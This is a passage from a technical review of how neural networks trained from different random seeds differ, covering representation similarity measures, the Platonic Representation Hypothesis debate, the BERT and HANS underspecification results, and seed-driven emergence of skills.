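Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one layer's responses to fit the other's as closely as possible. Projection-weighted CCA finds weighted sums of units in the two layers that correlate as strongly as possible, and averages those correlations. It is the most sensitive measure in this test, but it is too sensitive to the seed. By this measure, the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer of one model was from any other layer of that model.

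By CKA, models trained from two different seeds are about as far apart as a model is from a copy of itself reduced to 23 of its 768 directions. A high CKA between seeds is therefore weak evidence that they share anything beyond the largest distinctions. These measures also don't reliably predict behavior. In Ding and colleagues' hardest tests, which used unfamiliar inputs, the rank correlation between internal distance and difference in accuracy never exceeded 0.25.

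A stitching experiment joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small linear layer, and trains only the linear layer. If the combined network performs well, the upper layers can use the lower layers' output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews several such experiments. In one, early layers of image classifiers were more interchangeable than late ones. In another, networks trained without labels aligned closely with networks trained with them.

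Two networks can differ internally even when stitching them together works. The lower half may contain much information that the upper half never uses, and the added layer may extract information that the first network's own upper half ignored.

### Few neurons recur, and dictionaries of features have seeds too

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues applied neuron matching to language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They compared GPT-2 models from five seeds on 100 million tokens to find each neuron's closest match in the other models. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly rotating the other model's layer. Only 1–5% of neurons had matches that clearly beat this baseline. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families, such as neurons that respond to particular letters or to a position in the text.

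The low percentage could mean that the models learned different features, or that they spread the same features over their neurons in different ways, as networks A and B do.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to get around this. Each is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of a model's internal responses from just a few of them. Researchers often treat these directions as the model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed. When each dictionary had about 131,000 directions, only 30% of the directions in one had a match in the dictionary learned from a different seed.

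The language model was the same each time, so none of this disagreement came from the model. If someone trained one dictionary on each of two language models and found a 30% overlap, that would not be evidence that the models differ. They would need at least two dictionaries per model to check whether dictionaries from different models overlap less than dictionaries from the same model. Agreement also depends on the type of autoencoder, since an older type agreed more across seeds than the most popular one at the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down a model's responses but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

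### The same information about language

Runs could contain the same information even if they store it differently. *PolyPythias* tests this with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal responses, on seven tasks that include identifying parts of speech, names, sentence structure, sentiment and topic. Across seeds, the probes' scores followed similar curves, starting to improve around step 1,000 and mostly leveling off by step 10,000. Larger models ended with higher scores, but the curves had nearly the same shape at every size.

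The researchers also measured subspace angles, which compare the directions that two probes use. The angle is 0° if the directions coincide and 90° if they have nothing in common. The two probes came from consecutive checkpoints of a single run, so the angles don't measure agreement between seeds. By the end of training the angle had fallen to about 20°, which means that each run's directions were changing less from one checkpoint to the next. Part of that is probably due to the falling learning rate, which the angles roughly followed.

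Separately trained models have no common coordinates, so angles between the probes of different seeds would mean little unless the models were aligned first. The probes therefore show only that the runs made similar amounts of linguistic information available at about the same time. They don't show whether the runs used that information or stored it in the same way.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

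Huh and colleagues propose the much bolder Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different media are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know the world only by its shadows, which here stand for images and text.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks.

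They also prove convergence in an idealized world, where every event has exactly one picture and one caption. A learner sees pairs of observations and must judge whether they occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, the best learner represents observations a and b so that the product of their representations (multiplied entry by entry and added up, as in CKA) equals

ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + a constant,

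where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Two events that occur together four times as often as chance would predict get ln 4 ≈ 1.39 plus the constant. Their pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a learner trained on pictures and one trained on captions end up with the same table of similarities.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out most of what a picture contains. But runs that differ only in their seeds learn from the same observations, so if they reach the optimum, they share its table of similarities whether or not those observations represent reality well. Agreement between seeds therefore can't confirm the Platonic part of the hypothesis.

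The evidence comes mainly from comparing nearest neighbors. For each input, researchers find the ten inputs that each of two models represents most similarly, then count how many appear on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models also shared more neighbors with vision models on a set of 1,024 captioned pictures, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1. This means 1.6 of the ten neighbors were shared, compared with about 0.1 of the ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment or major differences.

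Jha and colleagues found evidence for shared geometry in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They translated text representations from one model's coordinates into another's without any examples of the same text in both. This would hardly be possible if the two sets of representations had unrelated shapes.

### Does the convergence survive better measurement?

CKA between unrelated representations isn't zero, and it tends to be higher for larger models. If two layers each vary along about 200 directions, comparing them on 1,024 inputs gives a CKA of about 0.2 even after shuffling one network's inputs. Larger models also have more layers, so the best-matching pair of layers scores higher by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by repeating the entire search on shuffled inputs and measuring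 how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the neighbor and CKA scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale. It reports that relations between inputs also converge globally, as measured by the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

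Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute parts of both conclusions. About 88% of the links that vision and language models share join an input to its nearest neighbor, so the supposedly global measure is mostly local. The correction can also erase a real trend in CKA, because it subtracts the highest score that any pair of layers reaches by chance. At fixed layers, corrected CKA still rose with model size in all four families they tested. But the trends are fragile, because in one family rescaling the responses differently reversed them for both CKA and nearest neighbors. Whether models converge globally therefore remains open.

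*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) raised another problem: the neighbor overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger test sets. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale. With more inputs, the ten nearest neighbors are closer, so the comparison depends on finer distinctions. They increased the number of inputs from 256 to 16,384 and fitted the rate at which overlap fell. The last column is calculated from those rates:

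| Models compared | Fitted exponent | Change in overlap with 64 times as many inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, different seeds | −0.01 | −4% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | −58% |
| A vision and a language model | −0.57 | −91% |
| Unrelated representations | −1.00 | −98% |

This is the debate's most informative result about seeds. Runs of the same recipe with different seeds agreed on fine distinctions about as well as on coarse ones, while vision and language models agreed mostly on coarse ones. The result rests on only four pairs of seeds at one model size.

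Shi and colleagues also found a case where runs from different seeds never agree. A linear autoencoder compresses its input with a matrix E and reconstructs it with a matrix W. Training with very small steps keeps EEᵀ − WᵀW constant, just as it keeps a² − b² constant in the a·b·x network, so part of the internal geometry comes from the initialization no matter how much data is used. In their experiments, none of 48 pairs of runs met the preset standards for agreement at any finite amount of data, and none of 500 pairs did in the limit of infinite data. When they added weight decay, which penalizes large weights, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onward. This fits Braun and colleagues' proof that, among solutions with the smallest weights, the data determine the internal similarities.

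Nonlinear image classifiers only partly matched the theory. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on both neighbors and distances. But all 96 pairs trained without weight decay also agreed on neighbors, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that they would not reliably agree.

Even perfect agreement between seeds would not settle the Platonic claim that representations converge to a single underlying reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic reading, partly because the world's events are not a representation, so representations cannot converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to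 inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. These objections seem right, but they don't affect the narrower question of whether seeds agree.

### One family of algorithms, different selections

For small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers can go beyond similarity scores and work out the algorithm. Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p, as on a clock. Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), took apart a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. It worked roughly like this:

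1. For some whole number k, called a frequency, place the input a on a circle at the angle θ_a = 2πka/p by storing its cosine and sine. Do the same for b.
2. Multiply these values to get the point at the angle θ_a + θ_b. For example, cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b. Passing a full turn makes no difference, just as in modular addition.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.
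4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

This network used five frequencies. One would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong ones. With k = 1 and p = 113, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. At k = 40 it scores −0.61, so using both frequencies clearly separates it from the correct answer.

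The frequencies a network uses depend on the seed. Multiplying every number by the same constant modulo 113 keeps correct sums correct but changes one frequency into another, so the task gives no frequency an advantage. Similarly, nothing in a layer favors one order of its units.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended this to other operations in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), including ways of shuffling a set of objects. Each shuffle is represented by a matrix instead of a point on a circle, and multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after another. For each operation, mathematicians have a complete list of the basic sets of matrices that work this way. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks used sets from this list, but which sets a network used and the order in which it learned them were arbitrary. Unlike the frequencies, these sets have matrices of different sizes,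 so symmetry can't fully explain the variation.

Sometimes the steps of the algorithm differ too. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues call the procedure above the Clock and describe an alternative, the Pizza, which averages the two points instead of multiplying. The average lies on a line through the circle's center, and the line's direction depends only on the sum a + b. If the two points are nearly opposite, the average is close to the center and that frequency gives little information, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. Small changes to the settings or the initialization could lead to either algorithm, or to both in one network. But many of these comparisons also changed the architecture, so we can't tell from them how often changing the seed alone would switch the algorithm.

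Researchers also disagree about what counts as the same algorithm. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on permutations and described a different algorithm from the one Chughtai and colleagues had reported. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

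In modular addition, then, networks trained from different seeds learn the same family of features (points on circles, one circle per frequency) but differ in which frequencies they use. There are 56 distinct frequencies for p = 113. Two networks that each used five at random would share fewer than one on average, and most such pairs would share none. When two networks share no frequencies, the CKA between their idealized representations of the input numbers is exactly zero, even though both run the same algorithm and give the same answers.

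Language has no comparable symmetry that makes its features interchangeable, which may be why nearest neighbors matched so well across the Pythia seeds. The recurring types of neuron in GPT-2 also suggest shared families of features. But nobody has a complete list of the features a language model could learn, so we can't tell how much of the difference between two seeds comes from learning different members of a shared family and how much from features unique to one seed.

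## How far do runs with equal test scores differ on unfamiliar data?

Runs can differ internally and still give the same answers on familiar inputs, as the modular addition networks do. Inputs from a new source can expose such differences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data, and the resulting models had nearly the same test score. On sentences of an unfamiliar kind, some were wrong every time and others were right about two thirds of the time.

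### One hundred copies of BERT

Each model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The training pairs came from the MNLI dataset. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of it.

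On new pairs from the same source, the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 pairs. All 100 models were right on 6,526 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526. Independent errors could spread the scores of equally good models over as much as 0.9 points, so there is little sign that some models were better than others on MNLI.

A model can get many of these pairs right by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. For the MNLI premise "Finally she turned back to him" and the hypothesis "She turned to him", this crude overlap rule gives the right answer, entailment, and so does a grammatical rule based on who did what to whom. But the two rules give different answers for the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". The overlap rule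 wrongly gives "entailment" because all the words match.

HANS is a test set of 30,000 artificial pairs that separates such rules. It only asks whether the premise implies the hypothesis, so guessing scores 50%. In these five of its thirty subcategories, the overlap rule is always wrong:

| Premise and hypothesis | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
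| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. → The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On pairs with subject and object swapped, the standard deviation between runs was 17 points. Each subcategory has 1,000 pairs on average, so independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. As on BLiMP, a model tends to get such similar pairs right or wrong together.

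McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that BERT is equally likely to reach, so the starting weights and the order of examples determine where a run ends up. They propose using a model with stronger built-in biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

Earlier experiments had found similar variation on artificial tasks. Weber and colleagues (2018) trained 50 networks to replace symbols. All scored above 99% on familiar inputs, but on one unfamiliar set their scores ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. The researchers in those experiments deliberately left certain kinds of example out of the training data. MNLI was not designed with such gaps, so the BERT result is more surprising.

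### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this problem. A training recipe is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If these models behave differently on other data, neither the recipe nor the test score ensures that training returns one that behaves as its users want.

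They contrast this with structural failure, where a model scores better on the training data by learning the wrong rule. In one case they cite, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the ink showed which spots had worried the doctors, a network that ignored it would have scored worse on data from the training source. We would expect every run to learn this shortcut. An underspecified recipe does not determine which rule a run learns, so different seeds can produce models with different shortcuts.

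This suggests a test. Train several models that differ only in an arbitrary choice such as the seed, check that their ordinary scores match, and then give them stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds:

- Stratified tests compare a model's performance on different subgroups of an ordinary test set, such as people with different skin types.
- Shifted tests draw inputs from a changed source, for example by adding noise to photographs.
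- Contrastive tests alter individual inputs and check whether the answers change as they should.

If the models get worse by different amounts on unfamiliar data, the recipe was underspecified, whereas a uniform drop may point to a structural problem. D'Amour and colleagues applied this test in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and found signs of underspecification in all four.

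On HANS, the runs differ in how well they handle swapped subjects and objects, but they all fail on passive sentences. This shared failure doesn't prove that the training data rewarded the mistake. MNLI might leave the treatment of passives as open as that of swapped subjects and objects, while BERT's pretraining or the fine-tuning procedure pushes every run toward the same wrong rule.

### Why unfamiliar data widen the spread

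Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose inputs of kind k make up a share s_k of a source, and a model's accuracy on them is a_k. Its overall accuracy is the sum of s_k·a_k, so the difference between two runs is

ΔA = Σ s_k Δa_k.

If pairs with swapped subjects and objects made up 0.1% of MNLI (an invented figure), two runs that differed by 66 points on a test set made entirely of such pairs would differ by only 0.066 points on MNLI, or about six of its 9,815 test pairs. The training loss is also an average over examples, so rare kinds of input have little influence on each step, and training corrects mistakes on them slowly.

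If a kind of input never occurs in training, training may not correct a network's mistakes on it. For example, suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ is 0 in every training example. The slope of the squared error with respect to w₂ is 2(f − y)x₂, where y is the desired output. This is always zero during training, so w₂ keeps its starting value. Runs can therefore agree on all inputs with x₂ = 0, but at x₂ = 1 their outputs differ by as much as their starting values of w₂ did. Weight decay would make the runs agree by shrinking w₂ toward zero in each of them, though not necessarily on the right answer.

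Leftover starting values can't be the main explanation for the BERT results, because the 100 runs shared nearly all their starting weights. The few new weights or the order of examples must have made training proceed differently in each run.

### The same networks on photographs and sketches

The spread also grows on shifted images, though it stays much smaller. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan scored the 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet on four additional test sets. These are the standard deviations between runs after removing the noise of a finite test set:

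| Test set | Relation to the training images | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | same source | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | meant to match the source | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | shifted | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | shifted, with many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | shifted, mostly sketches | 0.257 |

The standard deviation on sketches is more than seven times that on the validation set. But two random runs would typically differ by only about 0.3 points on sketches, which is far smaller than the differences on HANS.

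There was also little sign that runs that did well on one kind of unfamiliar data did well on others. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained only 0.1% of the variance between runs in accuracy on ObjectNet. The strongest relation was between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where accuracy on one explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other, probably because both contain sketch-like images.

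Jordan writes in the main text that the reason for the extra variance is unknown, but in an appendix connects it with a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024). They studied logistic regression, a simple classifier without hidden layers. Without pretraining, its runs varied more on inputs of a kind absent from the training data, because their answers to these inputs depended more on the initialization, much as in the example with w₂. Jordan takes the ImageNet results as evidence that the theory also holds for neural networks. The results fit the theory, but the experiment didn't vary initialization separately from data order, so it can't show which caused the extra variance.

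### Do robust seeds stay robust?

Networks with equal accuracy can also respond differently to small changes in familiar images. Le and Cao (2026) measured this with formal proofs in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. A network is certifiably robust on an image if a computer can prove that changing each pixel by up to a small amount ε never changes the network's answer.

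They trained ten small ResNets on the handwritten digits of MNIST and ten on Mars Frost, a set of images of the Martian surface with and without frost. For each network, they attempted the proof on 100 test images. At ε = 0.007, the proof succeeded for an average of 54.3% of images on the MNIST networks. The standard deviation of this share, the certified robustness, was 28.9 points, compared with only 0.057 points for accuracy. On Mars Frost, the standard deviation was 11.8 points for certified robustness and 0.198 points for accuracy.

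These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the contrast. Le and Cao stopped each run when its test accuracy reached a fixed threshold, so the accuracies were bound to be similar, and the runs may have trained for different lengths of time. The verifier was also limited to five minutes per image, so some robust networks may have failed because they were hard to analyze.

Le and Cao applied Jordan's split test to the 100 images to check whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6% at every ε they tried. On Mars Frost, it was between 31.1% and 83.4%. Both halves came from the same test set, so this is evidence about new images from a familiar source rather than about shifted data. The MNIST result still differs sharply from Jordan's result for accuracy, where doing well on one half hardly predicted doing well on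 the other.

The lower correlations on Mars Frost are what we would expect if the networks there really differ less. Let g be the standard deviation of the genuine differences between networks and n the standard deviation of the noise in a score on 100 images. Halving the number of images doubles the noise variance, so the expected correlation between the halves is

r = g²/(g² + 2n²).

In the case with the lowest correlation, the observed standard deviation was 5.9 points, which implies that g and n were both about 4 points. For MNIST at ε = 0.007, g is about 29 points and n about 2. However, the 31.1% estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only ten networks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −40% to 79%.

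### Shifts that do not separate the runs

Runs disagree little on many kinds of unfamiliar input. In at least 20 of the 30 HANS subcategories, the standard deviation in accuracy across the BERT runs was 2 points or less. In most of these, the overlap rule gives the right answer and almost every model is correct, while in the rest, such as passives, almost every model fails. So runs differ on unfamiliar data only if the rules they could have learned give different answers there and training doesn't lead them all to the same rule.

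Accuracy on familiar data also often predicts accuracy on shifted data. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained image models on images from some styles or sources and tested them on images from others. Once in-distribution accuracy was high enough, it was highly correlated with out-of-distribution accuracy, so choosing the model with the best in-distribution score gave nearly the best out-of-distribution score.

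This finding is compatible with large differences between seeds, because a test score can be useful for choosing between recipes even if it is nearly useless for choosing between seeds. The 100 models had between 3 million and 600 million parameters and differed in architecture and pretraining data, so some were much better than others overall. Runs of one recipe have almost the same in-distribution accuracy, so it can explain little of how they differ on unfamiliar data. For example, if every extra point of true accuracy on ImageNet brought an extra point on sketches, Jordan's figures would imply that true ImageNet accuracy explains only (0.034/0.257)², or about 2%, of the variance in sketch accuracy between seeds.

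The choice of pretrained model can matter far more than the seed. On OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects, Naganuma and colleagues reached 87.4% out-of-distribution accuracy with a larger pretrained model, while the best training algorithm for a standard ResNet-50 had reached 64.7%.

### From BERT to newer language models

*Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) repeated the HANS experiment with models of different sizes, including RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The figures below come from the paper's own training code. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 50% on HANS as a whole.

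| Model | Parameters | Runs | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Standard deviation on HANS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 5 | 80% | 52% | 0.4 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 16 | 84% | 69% | 4 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 3 | 86.5% | 77.8% | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 10 | 87.5% | 77.7% | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 3 | 90% | 82.1% | 1 |

BERT-base, the version McCoy and colleagues used, had the largest spread. Runs of smaller models agreed because they nearly always wrongly applied the overlap rule, and larger models made this mistake less often. BERT-base may have been at an unusually sensitive point between the two. However, some of these standard deviations come from only three runs, and an average over thirty subcategories can hide large differences on a few of them.

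The training code mattered even more than the seed. BERT-base averaged 54% on HANS when trained with a widely used software library and 69% with the researchers' own code, although both versions scored about 84% on MNLI. Longer fine-tuning also raised HANS scores, which earlier work cited by Bhargava and colleagues traced to a few HANS-like examples in MNLI that take longer to learn. The range from 0% to 66% comes from one modest model fine-tuned for three epochs. It is good evidence that models with equal test scores can learn very different rules, but it doesn't show how much current models differ.

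McCoy and colleagues suspected that their models would have differed even more if each had started from a separately pretrained BERT. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) supports this general idea, mostly in an artificial world. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers from different seeds on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups.

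The models' pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but their best accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. A 5% difference in loss isn't negligible, but accuracy still varied when Yang and Park compared runs with nearly the same loss. Only 15 of the 278 runs scored 30% or more, so an experiment with five seeds would have had a 76% chance of including none of them. Changing the fine-tuning seed had much less effect than changing the pretraining seed, except in borderline cases.

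Yang and Park also tested whether the models' internal representations were responsible. They trained two poor models to reproduce a good one's internal representations, which raised their accuracy on the mixed examples to 27–28%. Training them to reproduce the good model's next-token probabilities instead left them near the bottom, at about 7%. So pretraining runs with similar outputs can differ internally in ways that matter only when someone later trains them on a new task.

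Researchers also found differences between seeds in real language models, using the ten *PolyPythias* runs at each of two sizes. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Scores ranged from 21% to 32% for the models with 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% for those with 410 million. The wider range may be partly due to the two runs at that size that had loss spikes.

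There is little comparable evidence for larger models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), versions of a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with different seeds disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. With one seed, more training data seemed to reduce errors steadily, but the effect disappeared with three others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the usual sampling error. Seeds therefore still affect results in newer models, but these figures don't show whether runs differ more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

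## When do runs fall into separate groups instead of varying smoothly?

Most comparisons of seeds report an average and a standard deviation. These two numbers describe runs well if the scores bunch around the average, but badly if the runs fall into separate groups. Suppose 30% of a recipe's runs score 90% on a test and the rest score 10%. The average is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10 = 34%, and the standard deviation is 37 points. No run scores anywhere near 34%, but a reader who saw only these two figures would probably expect mediocre models that vary a lot.

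The average also doesn't show what changed when a recipe improves. If it rises from 34% to 50%, half the runs may now score 90%, or the bad runs may have improved from 10% to about 33% while the share of good runs stayed the same.

With only a few runs, it is easy to miss such groups or to see a split that arose by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three runs of one fine-tuning recipe, two scoring about 76% and the third 68.7%, and interprets the low score as an occasional failure rather than ordinary noise. That may be right, but if three scores are drawn from a single bell curve, the gap between the closest two is less than a tenth of the range from lowest to highest about one time in six.

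Mixed results across seeds don't imply separate groups either. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) tested whether a model learns faster from ordinary text if it first trains on artificial sequences of nested brackets. With the smallest models, this helped for some of the three seeds but not others in 22 of 48 settings. The benefit depends on the seed, but any smooth spread of effects around zero includes both gains and losses.

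### How a gradual change produces a sudden jump

Separate groups of runs may explain why some skills seem to appear abruptly when language models reach a certain size, even though loss falls smoothly as the models get larger. Researchers call this emergence. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the chance of a run acquiring such a skill changes gradually with size.

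One study trained small transformers from scratch to add and to count, using 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting networks had to write out every number between two given ones. They were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60.

At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that handled the longer problems and one that mostly failed. Highly successful runs first appeared when the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Beyond that point, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs rose gradually with size. The most common score jumped abruptly, and only at a larger size than the one where highly successful runs first appeared.

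An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed one scores 10%, and the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 34% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 10% or 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 66% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% | 90% |

Researchers usually train only one model of each size. Using the same seed for all of them doesn't link the models, because the starting weights it gives a small network have no meaningful relation to those it gives a large one. Each point on the curve is therefore a separate random draw. In this example, 57% of such curves would stay at 10% for a while, then jump to 90% and stay there, even though nothing special happens at the size where they jump. Another 41% would fall back at least once, and the remaining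 2% would be flat.

Of the 250 seeds in the counting experiment, seed 93 produced the sharpest jump and seed 205 the straightest line. A typical curve lies between these extremes.

A falling average can be misleading in the same way. When Zhao and colleagues made the counting networks wider, average accuracy first fell and then recovered, while the average among successful runs rose throughout. For example, if the share of successful runs drops from 60% to 40% while their average accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, and failed runs stay at 10%, the overall average falls from 55% to 42%.

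### Could the scoring create the groups?

In these tests, an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a network got each digit right independently with probability q, it would get a 40-digit answer right with probability q⁴⁰. This is 1.5% at q = 0.90, 13% at 0.95, 67% at 0.99 and 96% at 0.999. Networks with fairly similar accuracy per digit could therefore appear to fall into separate groups of failures and successes. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many emergent skills are a mirage created by scores of this kind.

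Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous measure of error. For each test problem x in the test set X, they took the loss on the token that the network f predicted worst, then averaged over problems:

error(f, X) = (1/|X|) Σₓ maxᵢ L(f(x₀…xᵢ₋₁), xᵢ).

L is the loss on token xᵢ, given the correct tokens before it. A small change in the network's probabilities changes this error only slightly, so there is no threshold. The addition runs still formed two groups. The failed counting runs were more spread out, but they still formed a visible bump in the distribution at the size with the clearest split.

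This rules out a threshold as the only cause, but a continuous measure can also stretch some differences and compress others, as q⁴⁰ does, so two peaks on one scale might be a single peak on another. The evidence for separate groups is stronger because they remain visible in accuracy, loss and the lowest probability a network gives to any correct token, though the last two are closely related.

### Relearning multiple choice

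Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate runs. They took the pretrained models Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with roughly 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights. They then trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They report 80 restarts per mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for some mixtures with the larger model.

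When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the smaller models scored close to 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10% MMLU questions, they split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around the level of guessing or better. So the groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, and much less in what it knew.

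The researchers checked the split at 10% by applying Hartigan's dip test to the models' loss on MMLU answers. The test finds the single-peaked distribution that best fits the runs' losses and measures the largest gap between that distribution and the observed one. If the losses came from a single-peaked distribution, a gap this large would appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments. The loss on the training data, however, had only one peak.

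The larger model's restarts did not split into groups at 10%, and all of them scored around chance or above. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, but they trained it for five epochs and the smaller model for two, so the extra training may have contributed.

These restarts are also an imperfect substitute for independent pretraining, because they all kept the same pretrained lower layers. The experiment shows that relearning a skill can split runs into groups, but Qwen models pretrained separately from scratch might split more often, less often or on different skills.

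### Attention patterns arrive suddenly

Independently pretrained language models show similar randomness on simple skills. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, the model family used in *PolyPythias*. In their main test, the prompt contained a string of numbers followed by all but the last item of the same string. A model had the skill if the token it assigned the highest probability completed the copy.

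Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, and those that did learned it at very different times. All ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average. The online explainer *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* describes one run in which the probability of the correct token rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. The saved checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so a change described as sudden usually happened within 0.7% of training.

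Baherwani and colleagues suspected that the models had been missing the right attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on every earlier one. They tested this by transplanting patterns backward in time:

1. Take the first checkpoint that has the skill and the checkpoint just before it.
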